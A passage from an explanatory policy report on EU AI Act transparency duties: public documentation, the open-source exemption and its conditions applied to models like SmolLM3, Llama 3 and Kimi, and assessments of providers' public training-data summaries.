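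Anthropic is not unusual in this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose publicly. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the areas where companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. New indicators and newly included companies account for part of the fall, so it does not prove that the same developers became much more secretive. It does suggest that a duty to document models for the authorities does little by itself to inform the public.

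### Should the documentation be public?

The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of their documentation, but does not require it. Its Safety and Security Chapter goes slightly further and calls for public summaries of safety reports where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Freedom of information law is unlikely to give the public access to the documentation, because it covers documents that the Commission holds, and most files stay with the provider. The law also has an exception for commercial interests, which can apply to files the Commission has obtained.

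The best argument for publication is that the AI Office cannot check much by itself. If it requests only what is strictly necessary, most of what providers write may never be read by anyone outside the company. Researchers could compare public figures across providers and notice implausible ones. Companies choosing between models could compare the figures before approaching any provider, and governments outside the EU could use them to plan for electricity demand.

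The main arguments for confidentiality are that it protects commercially valuable details and lets providers be more candid. A rival that knows a model's size, data and training methods can copy decisions that were expensive to test. A provider is also probably more willing to describe the weaknesses in its data to a regulator than to journalists and to rightsholders who might sue. In addition, publishing detailed results of adversarial testing could help attackers.

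These arguments for confidentiality are strong for training methods, data selection and unresolved vulnerabilities, but weaker for rough figures on size, compute and energy. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most and stay in business. Providers that use the form already prepare rounded figures for size and compute, and could publish these with little extra work. They would have to round the energy figure too, because a precise one would reveal the compute. Publishing these rough figures would expose the largest errors in outside estimates, though it would not correct every estimate.

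## What open-source providers are excused from

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source general-purpose AI models from two of the four duties in Article 53(1): keeping technical documentation for the authorities and giving information to downstream providers. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and usage. Under Article 54(6), providers outside the EU that meet the same conditions don't have to appoint an authorised representative. Neither exemption covers models with systemic risk.

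The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms what remains:

| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI file for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Annex XII information for downstream providers | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for non-EU providers | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public training summary | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | Yes |

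Some developers who share models openly have none of these duties. The Act does not apply to models developed solely for scientific research, and a developer is a provider only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says that the limits of "commercial activity" are still somewhat unsettled, but that hobbyists are unlikely to be covered. Some free releases must still count as commercial, because otherwise the open-source exemption would not apply to anything.

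### The three conditions

The licence and the published information are conditions in Article 53(2) itself. The third condition, that the provider does not monetise the model, comes from a recital. The European Commission gives examples for the licence and for monetisation in its guidelines:

| Condition | Compatible with the exemption | Not compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Free and open-source licence | Requiring credit; requiring the same terms for modified versions; proportionate safety restrictions; identity checks that do not discriminate | Research-only or non-commercial use; a ban on redistribution; an extra licence above a certain number of users; separate commercial licences for specific uses |
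| No monetisation | Optional paid support; paid premium versions or add-ons | Free for academics but paid for companies; compulsory support contracts; access only through the provider's own site, with fees or advertising; collecting personal data for anything but security |

The licence condition is the least clear, because the guidelines first say that a licence may restrict use only to ensure attribution and sharing on the same terms, but later also allow restrictions where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the model to develop weapons would probably be allowed, but a long acceptable use policy that also bans merely unwelcome uses probably would not.

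The monetisation rule allows a company to give away a model's weights and also sell access through its own API. Under the guidelines, selling access breaks the rule only if the provider's paid platform is the sole way to get the model.

The published usage information must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. This is stricter than Annex XII in one respect, because Annex XII does not list limitations.

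### How four models fare

SmolLM3 meets all the conditions. Hugging Face released it under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that should qualify according to the guide, and anyone can download the weights for free. The model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, so the architecture-based formula gives roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about twice the indicative threshold for a general-purpose AI model and a fiftieth of the threshold for systemic risk. Hugging Face therefore needs only a copyright policy and a public training summary.

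Llama 3-8B is not exempt, according to the same guide. Meta lets anyone download the model, but companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when it was released must ask for a separate licence. Few companies are that large, but the guidelines rule out this kind of threshold regardless of how many companies it affects. Meta released the model in 2024, so the company has until August 2027 to document it.

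Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a borderline case. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, describes its licence as the permissive MIT licence with one added paragraph. That paragraph requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The size threshold resembles the ones that the guidelines reject, but the licence would probably pass because the threshold triggers only a duty to give credit, which the guidelines allow.

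Kimi K3.1 Pro probably fails to qualify for the open-source exemption on two counts. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The K3 licence requires companies with annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement before they resell the model as a cloud service. Almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed that figure, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. K3.1 Pro has its own licence (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). If Moonshot kept the resale clause in it, the model does not qualify.

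The second problem is systemic risk. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, but models of this size normally use only a fraction of them for each token. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens, it would cross 10^25 FLOP if it used about 83 billion parameters per token, or 3% of the total, which is about the same share as Kimi K2 used. Initial training alone could therefore have come close to the threshold, and the cumulative total also includes later training and generating any private synthetic data. Even below the threshold, the Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. Franzen reports that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

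If either problem applies, Moonshot must prepare both sets of documentation and appoint an EU representative, even though anyone can download the weights. If the model has systemic risk, changing the licence would not remove these duties.

### The public training summary

The public training summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, to enforce their rights. The AI Office's template for it appeared in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), nine days before the duty began. It has three parts:

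1. **General information:** the provider, the model, and the types and approximate amounts of training data.
2. **Data sources:** public datasets, private datasets, content crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
3. **Data processing:** how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

A provider can complete every part of the template and still reveal little. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three ranges. It names OpenAI's crawler and one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The template calls for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI lists only kinds of website, such as patent repositories and government resources.

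At first, hardly any provider published a summary of its training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. By January 2026 a wider search had found four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a public training summary. They scored all five documents on up to 242 points, such as whether the provider gave a contact address. "Transparency" measures how clear and complete the information is, and "usefulness" measures whether people can find, understand and act on it.

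| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In one field of the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a yes-or-no question about its data by saying it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The scores measure how well a provider filled in the template, not whether its answers are true. They also favour providers with simple data. Bria AI, for example, says it trained its model only on licensed data, so it had much less to disclose than a company that crawls the web.

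The large providers published their summaries around the time enforcement began. The same research group, the AI Accountability Lab, counted 39 summaries on 7 August 2026 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The group complained that many were vague and hard to find, and that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. All six large providers that had no summary in January now have at least one, with transparency grades of C or C+. Small open developers such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France have the best grades.

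The list also names 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one. They include OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and several of IBM's Granite models, despite IBM's high score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The AI Accountability Lab calls this analysis preliminary, and some of the 46 may not need their own document. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5, for instance, also covers later releases of the same model.

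### What developers say on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts millions of models, many from small developers, so it is a good place to look for reactions to the AI Act. In September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards there, which are the descriptions attached to models, datasets and demo applications. Only 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act in a relevant way.

Of those, 1,129 included a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners said that their model complied, while others passed responsibility to users or the developer of the original model. Owners rarely explained how anyone had complied. On nine cards, owners claimed that all or part of the Act did not apply. One argued that a model was not a general-purpose AI model because its training compute was below the Act's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but that threshold is in the Commission's guidelines,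 not in the Act.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure compliance. A developer can publish a training summary without mentioning the Act, and the search covered only public pages in English. Most of the 4.2 million cards probably describe things that Article 53 does not cover, such as datasets, demos and lightly modified copies of other models. The tiny percentage is therefore weak evidence that developers are ignoring their duties.

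The paper suggests that some developers may rely on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions. It cites older studies that give this some support. One found that fewer than half of the models on the platform had a model card, and another that only 37.8% declared a licence in machine-readable form. A developer who grants no licence cannot qualify, even if anyone can download the weights. About two-thirds of models now have a card, but that count includes cards that are nearly empty.

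### Is the exemption justified?

The Act's recitals justify the exemption on the grounds that open-source models support research, innovation and economic growth, and that publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information already makes it highly transparent. The Hugging Face guide adds that some of the duties would be redundant or impractical for openly shared models. A volunteer project, for example, may not know who has downloaded its model or be able to answer all their questions.

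The main objection to the exemption is that weights reveal little about how the provider made the model. The European Commission partly concedes this, since it cites the lack of information on training data as the reason open-source providers must still publish a training summary. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, for example, Moonshot published the model's weights and code but only described how it collected the data, so outsiders could not reproduce the training.

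The exemption affects some kinds of information much more than others:

| Information | What the provider of an exempt model must disclose |
|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Public, and exact for anyone who downloads the weights |
| Capabilities and limitations | Public |
| Types and sources of data | Public, in the training summary |
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each type |
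| Data cleaning | Only copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
| Reasons for design choices | Nothing |
| Training compute and energy | Nothing |

Most downstream providers lose little from the exemption. They learn the exact size of the model, which the Model Documentation Form would not give them, and they can test the weights as much as they like. A company building a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, loses more. It can test how the model treats Polish CVs, but it has no right to ask how the provider filtered the training data or to get further information. If a national competent authority later investigates the tool, the AI Office may have no Annex XI file to pass on. The company can avoid this by choosing a model with full documentation.

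There is a reasonable case for excusing small developers from paperwork, but even the largest technology companies can use the exemption for any model below the systemic-risk threshold. Small developers have also coped well with the one document they must still publish. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), a Tech Policy Press article by the researchers behind the five-summary study, makes this point, arguing that open-source developers lead on transparency. However, the first to publish were mostly organisations that already cared about open data, so they may not be typical.

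The exemption is hardest to justify for compute and energy, because the amounts are large enough to matter and recording them would take little work. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, training a model just below 10^25 FLOP would use about 6,000 MWh. A provider near the threshold already has to estimate its compute to know whether it is exempt, and it can get a rough energy figure from the same records. Adding a line for each to the public training summary would supply most of the missing information without requiring the rest of the documentation.
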